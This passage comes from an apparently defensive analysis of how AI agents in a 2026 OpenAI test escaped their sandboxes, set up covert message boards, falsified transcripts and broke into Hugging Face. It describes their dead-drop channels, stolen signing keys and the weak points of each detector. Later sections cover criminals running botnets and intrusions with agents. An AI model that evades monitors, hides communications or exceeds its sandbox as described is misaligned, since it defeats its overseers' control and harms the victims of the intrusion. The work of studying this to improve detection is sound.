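| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual identity-related requests linked to Artifactory | Responders began stopping the tests that day and found the link to Hugging Face on 20 July |

A port sweep tries ports across a network to see which services respond. Port sweeps are easy to detect, and the tool detected this one on 27 June, two weeks before agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. The responders also identified the message board. But agents in ExploitGym are supposed to attack software, so a port sweep by one of them could easily have looked like part of the test. On most networks, real attacks are so rare that false alarms far outnumber them, but here attacks were so common that staff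 had to decide which ones the test allowed.

The responders' finding was apparently not widely shared. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board, or understand its significance, when they dealt with the outage eight days later. Under the company's new rules, staff who receive a severe alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

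*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Two employees had complained months before the incident that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to a New York Times report reproduced in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026). Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead quickly so that the models could come out on time.

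The last alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's own monitoring tool. Early on 20 July, responders disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They later removed Artifactory from the sandbox system.

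### Why outbound detectors had little to examine

In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board, but OpenAI does not explain how the team noticed it. The three later warnings came from a port sweep, an outage and unusual identity-related requests. A detector for outbound C2 looks for suspicious connections to the internet, but the messages went from a sandbox to an approved server on the same network. A beacon detector that records traffic at the network border, as Active Countermeasures recommends for RITA, would not have recorded the messages.

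Recording traffic inside the network would not have helped much. Many sandboxes were supposed to contact Artifactory, the package server, so a list of safe addresses or a popularity filter would have removed its traffic. Its name always resolved, so a detector that looks for failed lookups of machine-generated domain names would have found nothing, and the messages were in requests to the server rather than in name lookups. A flow record would have shown a sandbox exchanging data with the server, which also happens when an agent installs a package.

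Once agents could make Artifactory fetch outside pages, some of their traffic crossed the network border. But the connections came from Artifactory, which had legitimate reasons to download from the internet, and a border log would not show which agent had made the request. On 9 July, OpenAI's outbound controls blocked a direct connection from an agent that had taken control of the machine hosting its sandbox, and the agent then went through Artifactory instead.

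The activity was much easier to see in Artifactory's records. Between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July, agents added about 1.1 million message entries to the cache, or two to three a second. The cache held about 20 million entries when OpenAI copied it on 20 July. From a first inspection, Wijk and colleagues think less than 5% of the non-message entries came from ordinary use. An administrator who had looked through the entries would have seen that something was wrong.

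The information limit that Paxson and colleagues developed for name lookups could also work on the names in requests to Artifactory. The two file pieces that Wijk and colleagues reproduce are each about 200 characters long. If that is typical, the files alone came to well over 100 kilobytes per agent on average, far more than the 4 kilobytes that Paxson and colleagues allowed per domain per day. The first note in May would have been well under that limit. To stop it, OpenAI would have had to make the server read-only for agents, which would also have logged each refused attempt to write.

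The agents' transcripts were another source of evidence, but they were not perfectly reliable. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts in which an agent had falsified the record of a command or its output. All of these falsifications were small tests. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read. That is hard to reconcile with this finding unless those logs are separate from the transcripts.

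The agents were much more open in their reasoning, the text a model writes while working out what to do. They often wrote plainly that they were cheating or trying to deceive the scorer. But *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the reasoning of OpenAI's newer model Astra reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour, so monitoring reasoning may become less useful.

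### Administrator access without an implant

The agents' first methods of keeping access resembled those of human intruders. On 26 June they gained administrator rights on Artifactory and created two administrator accounts. They also installed plugins (scripts that add functions to the server) and used them to run commands on it from 29 June. The accounts and plugins were on the server itself, so its rebuild in early July removed them.

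On 13 July agents broke into the rebuilt server and stole the key it used to sign login tokens. A token identifies a user and lists what the user may do, and the server accepts it if the signature is valid. Anybody with the key can make a new administrator token at any time. Deleting the agents' accounts or cancelling their old tokens does not prevent this, so the defender has to replace the key.

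Agents left the key material, the means to decrypt it, and code for making tokens in a part of the cache that anyone could read without logging in. On 19 July, agents in a separate test, running a different model, found these files and used them to regain administrator access, which OpenAI points out did not require an implant.

For the six days in between, the agents did not need any program to keep running or contact anyone. A network monitor would have had nothing to detect until an agent fetched the files, and would then have recorded only a download from the package server. Defenders have a better chance when an agent uses the new token, because a server that keeps a list of the tokens it has issued can flag an administrator token that is not on the list. Searching shared storage for keys would also be worthwhile after any break-in involving agents.

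The behaviour may also have survived the rebuild through training. The rebuild deleted the agents' messages but did not change the model that would drive most of the July activity, which OpenAI had trained while the earlier board was available. OpenAI found that training had rewarded agents for using improvised channels, and that the sharing of unauthorised data rose sharply during one of the training runs. PHASEONE10841 found the directory method by trial and error and did not know about the other board already running on the server that day, so the model seems to have learned a habit of looking for channels and not simply remembered where one was.

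### The public wikis

Other agents left messages on the public internet. On 4 September 2026, Von Arx, Slade Byrd, Kitts and colleagues published about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's, in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (2026). The report, on the site Collusion.wiki, is mainly about DSEwiki, a German-language programming wiki that had received only 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents had to look up facts online and answer a series of questions, some within about a minute. They used the wiki to share answers and ways around their sandbox limits.

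OpenAI had meant to let these agents read the web but not write to it. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, explains that the old wiki software accepted edits through the type of request that normally fetches a page. A filter that blocked other types of request therefore could not distinguish saving a message from reading a page.

Agents first tried to edit a public wiki other than DSEwiki on 11 May, a day before the first request on Artifactory. They reached DSEwiki on 24 May. A moderator began deleting their posts on 2 June, but the agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. When an agent noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, it made a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ". Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) counts 3,700 names that agents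 gave themselves over six weeks.

The wiki's owner could detect this easily. Thousands of edits a week on a nearly abandoned site are obvious without any statistical test, and a moderator noticed the posts by hand. Detection would have been harder for OpenAI. A filter that discards popular sites would have kept DSEwiki, but agents doing web research visit obscure sites all the time. Von Arx and colleagues also describe SSH tunnels and "heartbeats", which agents set up to find out when their runs would be terminated. A beacon detector might have flagged the heartbeats if they were regular and lasted long enough.

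Von Arx and colleagues found the wiki with the help of a language model rather than by monitoring traffic. After the attack on Hugging Face, they asked Kimi K3 what kinds of website an agent with read-only access could write to. Its suggestions included early wikis, so they searched those and found the posts. They think the agents posting on the wiki were probably a different group from the ones on Artifactory.

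They also believe that OpenAI knew about the wiki. Internet addresses linked to the company first visited it on 21 June, and the agents abruptly stopped posting the next day, apart from a brief return on 1 and 2 July. Nolan reports that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it, and did not disclose when it found out. If staff saw the wiki in June, OpenAI had evidence of a second message board before on-call staff decided on 27 June to let the ExploitGym run continue. There is no public evidence that the on-call staff knew about the wiki.

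More sites soon turned up. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, had an AI agent search for names and phrases from the published posts. He belongs to a volunteer group that has traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high-school chemistry class. Most of these sites have only a few posts, and many of the finds are unconfirmed. Von Arx and colleagues have added ten sites to their report, and Fortune (2026) quotes a researcher as saying the new finds suggest activity before and after the period first reported. By 10 September OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki.

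OpenAI is now restricting outbound connections from its research clusters to a small set of approved destinations, with separate controls to detect attempts to get around the limits. It claims that its current reasoning monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

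## The Hugging Face intrusion: command and control on public web services

OpenAI's agents could exchange messages on the boards inside OpenAI's network, but to attack Hugging Face they also had to send commands to another company's servers and get the results back. They did this through free web services, accounts whose owners had accidentally exposed their credentials, and Hugging Face's own public platform, and never set up a server for it.

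Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents. Hugging Face followed with a detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July, and OpenAI published its technical report a month later.

### From 9 to 13 July

Hugging Face recovered records of 17,613 actions, according to its interactive replay, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*. The actions ran from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. The daily counts in the table come from noze's summary of the timeline, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

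| Date | Recovered actions | Main events |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 | Agents take over an application on a cloud platform and set up outside channels |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | Agents find 14 exposed Hugging Face access tokens and gather information about their target |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | Agents run commands on Hugging Face's servers, start the five-second loop and gain administrator rights |
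| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | Agents copy private data and connect an outside machine to Hugging Face's private network |
| Monday 13 July | 1,130 | Agents copy source code, and Hugging Face cuts off their access |

On 9 July, agents took over an application that runs code visitors submit. A customer of the cloud company Modal had put it on the internet without requiring a login. Hugging Face calls this machine the launchpad because the agents used it as a base for the rest of the attack. Accounts differ on when the agents got in. noze dates the first commands with full control of the machine to 04:01 UTC, while OpenAI dates the first code execution there to 08:30. The earlier time is probably more accurate, because Hugging Face had some of the agents' logs from the launchpad.

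A detector on Hugging Face's network would have had far fewer events to work with than the 17,613 actions available to investigators afterwards. Hugging Face retrieved those logs while it was stopping the attack, according to the extracts from its timeline in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Before then, it could not have seen what happened on the launchpad. About 28% of the actions date from 9 and 10 July, before the agents had broken into any of Hugging Face's servers.

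### A command file in a public dataset

At 16:07 UTC on 11 July, an agent ran its first command on a Hugging Face dataset worker, one of the machines that open uploaded datasets and prepare them for display. Repeating the break-in for each new command would have been slow, so an agent installed a small script.

Every five seconds, the script downloaded a command file from a public Hugging Face dataset. If the file contained new commands, the script ran them and uploaded the output to the same dataset, in files specific to that worker. When the script started, it also uploaded a description of the machine and its network, along with temporary cloud credentials. The agents wrote commands to the dataset and read the results there, without ever contacting the workers directly. OpenAI calls this a pull-based channel. Because the worker always made the connection, a firewall that refused incoming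 connections would not have blocked the channel.

This was a dead drop in which all communication went through the legitimate service. Agents eventually ran code on 41 workers. If scripts on all of them had polled the dataset at once, it would have received about eight requests a second, which is not much for a platform that serves datasets.

The traffic blended in even better than it does with most dead drops, because the workers exist to fetch datasets from Hugging Face. Grouping traffic by program, as Elastic's beaconing software does, might not have separated the script from the worker's normal activity either, because both used Python.

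Unlike most victims, Hugging Face also ran the service that the agents used as a dead drop, so it could see the account, the files and the address that each request came from. A dataset worker often needs to read a stranger's public dataset, but is much less likely to need to upload files to one every time a command file changes.

The dataset also let agents share results. On the evening of 11 July, an agent in a separate evaluation read four of the result files without contacting any of the workers. It obtained information from inside Hugging Face's network, but its only traffic was a few downloads from a public website.

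### Capture services, paste sites and relays

According to noze, the agents' main control channel was a request-capture service, a tool developers use to test software. The service provides a temporary web address and displays a log of every request sent there, so one program can leave a message by sending a request and another can read it. The agents used more than a hundred such addresses, each only once.

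They put more programs on paste sites, which publish any text a visitor submits, and on file-drop sites. They also stored programs, stolen credentials and replies from other services in somebody else's account on a software storage service. The credentials for that account were already public. According to OpenAI, they used the account from 9 to 13 July.

When the agents could not connect to a destination directly, they sent requests through relays, including the launchpad and an open web relay hosted on Hugging Face's own platform. They also combined a web-testing site with a service that takes screenshots of web pages. The screenshot service loaded a page that fetched the information an agent wanted, then returned a picture of the result, and the agent extracted the text from it. A monitor that searches outgoing traffic for text resembling a password or an access key would not detect one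 in an image.

The agents devised a common message format for these channels. ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026) explains that each message carried its type, a channel name, a sequence number and a checksum for detecting errors. A program could therefore reassemble a long message in order, whether the pieces came from a capture service, a dataset or the text of an error message. If one service became unavailable, the agents could switch to another.

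Hugging Face describes the result as "self-migrating command-and-control". Conficker's author also prepared a fallback, a peer-to-peer channel, but had to build it into the worm before releasing it. The agents could add a channel during the attack, after finding out what the defenders had blocked.

Human attackers use the same kinds of service. IntelFusions' *Russia's APT28 hides its spy traffic in a free web tool* (2026) describes a campaign that the security company Recorded Future attributes, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a Russian military intelligence group. Between September 2025 and April 2026, the group targeted government, diplomatic and defence organisations in Romania, Spain and Türkiye. Its malware communicated entirely through a free request-capture service, using Microsoft's Edge browser to make the requests, and had no control server or domain of its own.

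The use of a request-capture service therefore does not show that an AI agent is responsible for an attack. The Hugging Face attack was more distinctive in how many channels the agents built in four and a half days and how readily they switched between them. Even that is only weak evidence of an AI agent, since a human group with good automation could do the same.

### The 181 nodes on the private network

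The agents also used Tailscale, an ordinary remote-access product that Hugging Face uses to connect its machines. Tailscale creates an encrypted private network between computers in different places. On 11 July, agents took a reusable Tailscale enrolment key from a store of 136 secrets on Hugging Face's servers. The key was meant for temporary machines that test new code.

Accounts of the intrusion disagree about what the number 181 refers to. noze writes that an agent "reached 181 enrolled devices", which suggests that the agent could reach 181 of Hugging Face's machines. According to Tailscale (2026), the agents copied the key to several outside sandboxes and used it to add 181 nodes of their own.

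Tailscale's version is more convincing because the company makes the product that registers the nodes, and its explanation fits the way the agents worked. Each new sandbox began with a fresh identity and none of the earlier tools, so it would have had to join the private network again. The figure of 181 is therefore best read as the number of enrolments over the whole attack, not the number of computers the agents controlled at once.

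Tailscale also writes that the enrolments took place over several days. By OpenAI's dates, just under 42 hours passed between the theft of the key and the last recorded action, so enrolments averaged at least four an hour. That rate might not look suspicious for a key meant for short-lived test machines. The location of the enrolled machines is a better clue, because the agents' sandboxes were outside Hugging Face's test system. Tailscale recommends replacing reusable keys with short-lived proof of identity from the cloud provider, which an agent could not simply copy to a machine elsewhere.

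After joining the network, the agents turned off traffic reporting in their copy of the Tailscale software. This removed only half of the evidence, because the machine at the other end of each connection can also record it. A company can set an alarm for connections that only one end has reported, but it has to turn on these flow records and write the rule beforehand, which Tailscale admits is a lot of work. According to noze, Hugging Face did have network flow records of some kind and used them after the attack to rule out bulk copying from an internal database.

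### HiddenLayer's two repositories

Most of these details come from the companies involved. The security company HiddenLayer had independent evidence, because its monitoring software found two public Hugging Face repositories while the agents were using them as dead drops.

HiddenLayer's *Dead Drops in Public* (2026) reports that the company catalogued 544 objects and retrieved 510 of them. The web page for the company's longer white paper, *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion*, gives 547 and 510, a difference that does not affect the findings. The uploads began at 17:01 UTC on 11 July, less than an hour after the first command on a Hugging Face worker, and continued for 8 hours and 36 minutes, averaging about one object a minute.

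The repositories contained the source code of dozens of named tools, command output, stolen files and four separate C2 implementations. Having several C2 implementations is a problem for detectors trained to recognise a particular tool, such as Parssegny and colleagues' classifiers for Cobalt Strike. A classifier trained on one of the agents' C2 programs might not recognise the other three, and all four appeared within a single day.

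The agents were also careless in ways that could have helped a defender. They encrypted stolen secrets but usually compressed their heartbeats, the short messages showing that a program is still running, without encrypting them. These messages contained plain-language labels for commands, and HiddenLayer learned most of the infrastructure names in its report from them. Hugging Face stored the files on its own platform, so it could have read the unencrypted ones without decrypting any network traffic.

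Activity on the compromised machines was also repetitive. One agent used the same exploit against six copies of a service within six minutes, with identical results. At one point, four processes were running on the same machine, each connected to a different dead-drop repository. An agent then stopped its own persistence process and started a new one, leaving the duplicates alone. A human intruder would normally avoid such repetition, because each unnecessary process gives defenders another chance to notice the intrusion.

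HiddenLayer saw this as the work of a capable actor with limited memory and no coherent strategy, although it could not tell whether several agents were working in parallel. OpenAI later reported that agents in separate evaluations reproduced one another's methods, which makes parallel work more likely. Some of the duplication may therefore reflect poor coordination among the roughly 700 agents in the attack rather than any one agent's limited memory.

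Anyone could read the two repositories during the attack. They contained a cloud credential that remained valid until 00:13 UTC on 12 July and a database credential with no expiry date. Human attackers have good reason to hide credentials from rivals. The agents left these in public, which gave other intruders a way into the same systems.

HiddenLayer acknowledges that the two repositories cover less than nine hours of the roughly 108-hour attack and that many of the files are encrypted. It also says the files do not prove who created them, although their contents fit the accounts that Hugging Face and OpenAI published.

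### Almost a million short links

Another public trail stayed online for more than two months. *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published by Swarm traces on 25 September 2026, describes how agents stored programs in a link-shortening service, which turns a long web address into a short one that redirects to it. The agents' sandboxes could initially fetch web pages but not submit data to them, and the agents got around this limit by creating short links.

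The agents created almost a million links. Each held a fragment of data and pointed to the next link, so a program could follow the chain and reassemble the data. The investigation began when staff at the startup Parse learned that OpenAI's agents had tried to use its product in June. They looked through public records from services that scan web addresses and found about a dozen linked fragments that formed a program for scanning Hugging Face's internal network.

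The investigators then collected millions of links from the time of the attack and decoded more than 80,000 payloads within two weeks. The agents had used hundreds of encodings. Some were simple, and others had several layers of compression and encryption, with the keys stored in different chains of links. A detector that searches for one known encoding would have found only a small part of these payloads.

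Hugging Face confirmed that the payloads matched ones from its own investigation. It already knew that the agents had used link shorteners, but it did not know about this collection of links. Swarm traces also reports that agents tried to delete evidence of their exploits, but these links survived those attempts and the clean-up at Hugging Face.

By September, Hugging Face had revoked the credentials in the payloads, so the links no longer gave direct access to its systems. But another agent could still read the programs. Hugging Face could rebuild its own servers, but it could not remove data from a service without knowing the data was there.

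The link-shortening company had the best chance of noticing the channel early, because almost a million new links containing fragments of encoded data should stand out if anyone counts them. On the networks at either end, each visit would have looked like an ordinary web request.

### Testing the channels against the older methods

**Beacon detection.** The five-second loop produced the regular contacts that a periodicity test requires. The script could have run for well over a day before Hugging Face cut off access, longer than the 12 hours of traffic that Active Countermeasures asks for.

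Other traffic between the same worker and the platform would not have hidden the pattern. Suppose a worker polls exactly every five seconds for a day and also makes 20,000 requests at random times. In a spectrum computed from one-second slots, the peak for the five-second cycle would still be more than a thousand times as high as the largest peak from the random requests. But with ten-second slots, which BAYWATCH uses in some of its coarser data, every slot contains a contact and the pattern disappears.

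The main obstacle is that a filter for popular or trusted sites would remove traffic to Hugging Face's platform before the test began. Without the filter, the test would probably also flag many harmless programs, since servers often poll a queue for their next job. An analyst would need to know which dataset a worker was polling, and an ordinary flow record does not include that.

Traffic to the request-capture service might have been easier to find. These services usually give every user an address on the same website, so a network log would show repeated visits to one site instead of a hundred unrelated ones. A dataset worker has little reason to visit a tool for testing web requests, so a filter for rare destinations would keep the traffic. However, some of the agents' traffic never crossed Hugging Face's network. Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) dates the first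 upload to a capture service to 14:11 UTC on 9 July, two days before the agents ran a command on a worker.

**Machine-generated domain names.** The agents in this intrusion got new addresses from existing services and are not known to have used a DGA. On most capture services, the part of the address that changes comes after the domain name, so DNS lookups don't include it. Some put a random string in front of the domain name instead. A classifier that scores names individually might flag these strings, but Pleiades would not, because it relies on failed lookups and these succeed.

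Swarm traces reports that agents used name lookups to send out stolen data. The covert-channel analysis of Paxson and colleagues would have caught this only if the volume exceeded their daily limit of 4,096 bytes per machine and domain. A set of temporary cloud credentials takes up perhaps one or two kilobytes, so it would go undetected. The agents also stole a 16-megabyte archive, almost 4,000 times the limit, but they copied it through a public dataset rather than name lookups.

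If the launchpad made the lookups, they never passed through Hugging Face's name servers. On 12 July, agents looked up the names of Hugging Face's databases through a relay that used DNS over HTTPS, so Hugging Face's name servers would have had no record of those lookups either.

### How Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face's detection software flagged the intrusion because alerts from several systems fitted together; no single anomaly revealed it. The company writes that the software uses a language model to separate real signals from daily noise in security data. Combining signals can remove many false alarms, as the second test did in the earlier base-rate example, provided that the signals don't share a harmless cause such as a faulty software update.

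A language model might be useful here because it can read alerts in different formats. For example, it could connect a worker's unexpected request for cloud credentials with a new container that can access the host machine's files. A fixed rule can do the same, but only if someone thought of the connection in advance. The security company Vectra AI also credits correlation with catching the attack, saying the anomalies were just noise when viewed separately. Neither account gives a false-positive rate for Hugging Face's software, which makes it hard to tell how well the method works on a normal day.

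According to ZenML, an AI security agent connected the signals but underestimated how serious they were and did not page the staff on call. But noze writes that correlation was missing during the attack. The accounts could both be true if the agent linked the events but rated them too low for a person to see the connection in time. Either way, a lack of signals did not cause the delay in the response.

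Hugging Face's disclosure does not give the time of the first alert, but the known times set an upper limit on the response time. The agents first read private files from a worker at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July and ran their first command there about eleven and a half hours later. Their last recorded action was on Monday afternoon, after Hugging Face had cut off network access. This was nearly 58 hours after they read the first file and 46 hours after they ran the first command.

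That was more time than the agents needed. OpenAI reports that they went from running code on one worker to having administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours. A responder who saw the alert on Sunday morning would have been too late to prevent this. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week.

Hugging Face also used language models to investigate the attack. It first tried commercial models, but their safety rules blocked requests that contained real attack commands, so it ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. The model helped work out how the agents had encoded their data. A simple search of the logs had found only about a quarter of the secrets that investigators eventually recovered. Hugging Face estimates that the analysis took hours instead of days.

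That result is a warning for companies that search outgoing traffic for passwords and keys. Even if Hugging Face had decrypted and searched all the relevant traffic during the attack, a simple search would probably have missed most of the stolen secrets.

### Elastic's list of matching rules

Elastic calls the attack path familiar and argues that existing products could have detected much of the attack. In a post published after Hugging Face's timeline, the company matched each stage to rules that its customers can already turn on. The stages include abuse of the dataset worker, credential theft and movement between clusters.

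This is plausible, since Hugging Face also writes that a capable human could have found and used the same weaknesses. But Elastic wrote its list already knowing how the attack worked, and it sells the software. A rule that appears to match a stage of the attack may fail on the actual data or produce so many false alarms that nobody reads them. A fair test would run the rules on Hugging Face's records from the days before the attack and from the attack itself, then count the correct alerts and the false alarms.

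More rules would not have prevented the delay in the response either. Several of Hugging Face's systems had already produced signals, and another alert with the wrong priority could have been left over the weekend like the others. The stages in Elastic's summary mostly concern activity on the machines and in the clusters, where the agents' behaviour was much more unusual than their web traffic.

ZenML reports that Hugging Face later added tools to flag access tokens used from unexpected places, which deals more directly with the dead drops. The agents were writing to public repositories with other people's tokens, and the owners had presumably never used those tokens from inside a Hugging Face dataset worker. This check does not depend on the timing of the requests, the domain name or the encoding of the messages, but it requires access to the service's own records, which Hugging Face had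 only for the channels on its own platform.

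## Criminal operations that use AI agents to run their infrastructure

The agents in the following cases worked for criminals and mostly did what the criminals wanted. They were not rogue agents, and nothing they did is evidence that an AI system would seek access for its own purposes. The cases do show what an agent builds when somebody wants a control channel, and how quickly it can build it. In all four main cases, the most revealing evidence was text an agent had written or received, such as session logs and script comments, while network traffic revealed much less.

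### Moving a botnet's server

Trend Micro's *Six Minutes to Compromise*, published in July 2026, analyses 200 session logs from Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. The logs come from one criminal, known as "bandcampro", and cover 19 March to 21 April. Among other projects, he controlled eight computers at a dental clinic and had access to its database. He typed requests in Russian, such as "which machines are online?", and the agent turned them into commands for the control server. Trend Micro does not explain how it obtained the logs.

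The clinic's computers originally connected through tunnels run by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, but firewalls and antivirus products had begun to block the tunnels. On 23 March the criminal had the agent write a two-page description of this system, then started a session to replace it. In the new system, he left commands on a server, and the infected machines collected them over encrypted web connections.

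| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:42 | The criminal tells the agent to start on the move |
| 12:48 | The new server and its tunnel are running |
| 14:20 | The criminal returns from a break, and no infected machines have connected |
| 15:12 | The agent finds that Cloudflare is dividing traffic between the old and new servers |
| 15:22 | The criminal shuts down the old server, and all the machines reconnect |

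The six minutes in the title cover only the server's setup. The botnet took two hours and 40 minutes to become fully operational again, though the criminal was away for much of that time. The agent fixed several server errors without help and worked out why the machines were missing, but a person had to switch off the old server.

During this session the agent made 59 unrequested suggestions or improvements. Trend Micro counts the two together, so it is unclear how many were changes the agent made without asking. Coding agents often end an answer by offering a next step, so the count alone is weak evidence that this one exceeded its instructions. The agent also refused some requests. Although the criminal had given it a file presenting the work as authorised security testing, it would not build a self-spreading program, and he moved on to something else.

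Trend Micro attributes 89% of the text in the logs to the agent and 11% to the criminal. It also reports that the agent wrote twelve times as many words as the criminal, although those percentages imply only about eight times as many. Language models are wordy, so the agent's share of the text is a poor measure of how much of the work it did.

Each infected machine contacted the server every five seconds, the same interval as the loop on Hugging Face's workers in July. But these machines were contacting a criminal's server, so excluding traffic to trusted websites would not have hidden them. Trend Micro thinks the traffic would be very hard to tell from ordinary web browsing except by its regularity, which beacon detectors measure. Flow records might show only Cloudflare's addresses, which many harmless sites share, so an analyst would do better with a log that includes site names.

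The 3% popularity filter that Daihes and colleagues used would have removed the control server if the clinic had 266 devices or fewer, because the eight infected machines would then have made up at least 3% of them.

### Rebuilding speed and takedowns

The instructions for running the botnet fit into three text files totalling about 5 KB, or four printed pages. One is meant to persuade the agent that the work is authorised, another describes the system and how to operate it, and the last explains how to restore it on a new server. The bundle that the agent prepared in March also contained the server's code, so the three files may not be everything needed to run the botnet. Trend Micro argues that this hardly matters, since an agent could rewrite such simple code within minutes.

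If a defender removes the control server each time it has been running for D hours, and the attacker needs R hours to restore service, the botnet is available for a share of the time equal to

D / (D + R).

The table compares an invented attacker who needs three days with one who needs the two hours and 40 minutes from the logs.

| Server runs before each takedown | Available with a three-day rebuild | Available with a rebuild of 2 h 40 min |
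|---|---|---|
| One week | 70% | 98% |
| One day | 25% | 90% |
| Six hours | 8% | 69% |

A takedown once a day seriously hinders the slower attacker, but defenders would have to remove each of the faster attacker's servers within 2 hours and 40 minutes to keep its botnet offline half the time.

Lists of known bad addresses lose value for the same reason. An entry is useful only until the attacker abandons the address, and an attacker who can move to a new one in an afternoon has little reason to keep the old one. The same applies to file names and other details of the implant, because the attacker can ask the agent for a new version with different ones. Trend Micro therefore recommends looking for behaviour, such as repeated outbound polling or system tools running from unusual folders.

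The calculation should not be taken too literally, because attackers could already rebuild servers quickly with a prepared script before they had agents, and Trend Micro does not measure how long a competent person would have taken over the same move. The agent probably helped most because it could diagnose problems when the prepared steps failed, which the criminal might not have been able to do.

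The calculation also holds only if infected machines can find the new server. In March they apparently could, because both servers were behind the same domain name and Cloudflare divided the traffic between them. If Cloudflare or the domain's registrar had disabled that name, a new server could still have been ready in six minutes, but it would have had no machines to control. Trend Micro describes no domain generation algorithm or other fallback. The infected machines would also have kept trying the dead address every five seconds, making them easy to find. Trend Micro advises defenders to combine takedowns with network blocking and to watch for these reconnection attempts.

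If a rogue agent left such files in a public store, as OpenAI's agents did with their tools in July, a later agent could rebuild the server from them.

### Borrowing other people's models

A commercial model provider can close a criminal's account. Poireault (2026), in *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*, describes an agent that avoids this by searching the internet for models that their owners have left open to anyone, a practice called LLMjacking. The owners pay for the computing, and the criminals stay anonymous.

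Symantec's researchers found the agent with a honeypot, a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. In the summer of 2026, they captured the agent's complete instructions. Any agent that uses someone else's model risks this exposure, because whoever runs the model can read everything the agent sends it. The instructions included about 74 tools for jobs such as scanning for targets, stealing databases and managing botnets. The design allowed the agent to take up to 100,000 actions without human approval.

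The criminals who wrote the instructions have not been identified, and it is not known how much of their plan they carried out. The decoy did not run the agent's tools, so Symantec saw the design and an attempt to use a model, but no completed attack. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes the agent as stealing credentials and mining cryptocurrency, but the captured instructions cannot establish that it did either. The news report *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) calls the agent rogue, but the agent was following its operators' instructions.

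The traffic from such an attack is spread over several networks. The owner of the borrowed model receives requests from a stranger, and because these connections come from outside, detectors for outbound beacons are little use. The organisation under attack sees scans and break-in attempts, but not the conversation with the model.

The owner's logs are likely to contain many requests from strangers anyway. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) reports that 14 decoy model servers received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses in four weeks. About three quarters of the requests only took inventory, for example by listing the available models. Only about 6% of the addresses, or roughly 680, sent a request to generate anything. Investigating every visitor would waste a lot of time, but any text generation by an outsider on a private model justifies an alarm. Requiring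 a login would prevent most of this unauthorized generation.

Criminals who break into a company can also take over the AI service it runs. Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, warns that this lets them hide their instructions to agents among the company's normal AI traffic. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Helped Breach an Enterprise Network in Under 10 Hours* describes an intrusion in which the attacker boasted of using advanced models during ransom negotiations. The boast is not strong evidence, because a criminal demanding money has a reason to sound formidable. Unit 42 also found signs of several agents working in parallel and structured files that passed information from one session to the next. These files served the same purpose as the notes on OpenAI's message boards.

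### Web shells handed over to agents

*Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) describes campaigns in which attackers used agents to break into several kinds of system with standard tools. *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* (Faisal, 2026) reports more than ten of these campaigns between July and September 2026, with targets in government, logistics, education and other sectors.

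Each attack began with a human attacker placing a web shell, a small program that runs commands it receives in web requests, on a vulnerable web server. The attacker then gave an agent this access and a goal, such as finding the payment system, and the agent searched for passwords, gained higher privileges and moved to other machines. The Jerusalem Post's *AI cyberattacks are 1600% faster than humans, Palo Alto Networks reveals* reports that people still drive most attacks, although the agents could change their approach after a failure without waiting for new instructions.

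A web shell reverses the usual direction of C2. Commands arrive as requests to a public server, which routinely accepts requests from unknown clients, and the output can return in the replies. The server doesn't have to call out at regular intervals or look up a control server's name. However, the agents did report back and check in with the software coordinating them, so a beacon detector may have had some outbound traffic to examine.

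Cloud logs would have been more useful in at least one case. An agent obtained the cloud credentials of a server at an American hospitality and gaming company, then listed resources in 20 Amazon cloud services across eight regions. If it checked every service in every region, it made at least 160 requests. A server normally uses its credentials for a few fixed jobs, so sudden requests to list resources across many services and regions should stand out.

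Dekel and Fakterman recognised the agents partly by their habits, which included section headings and unusually detailed comments in shell commands. Faisal writes that the headings appeared in every campaign, but this may overstate how reliable they are as a sign. If researchers use the headings to decide which campaigns involve agents, they will miss agents that don't write them. The traces also do little to identify the people behind an attack, because the agents write new code for each target.

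### An agent that stole its own keys

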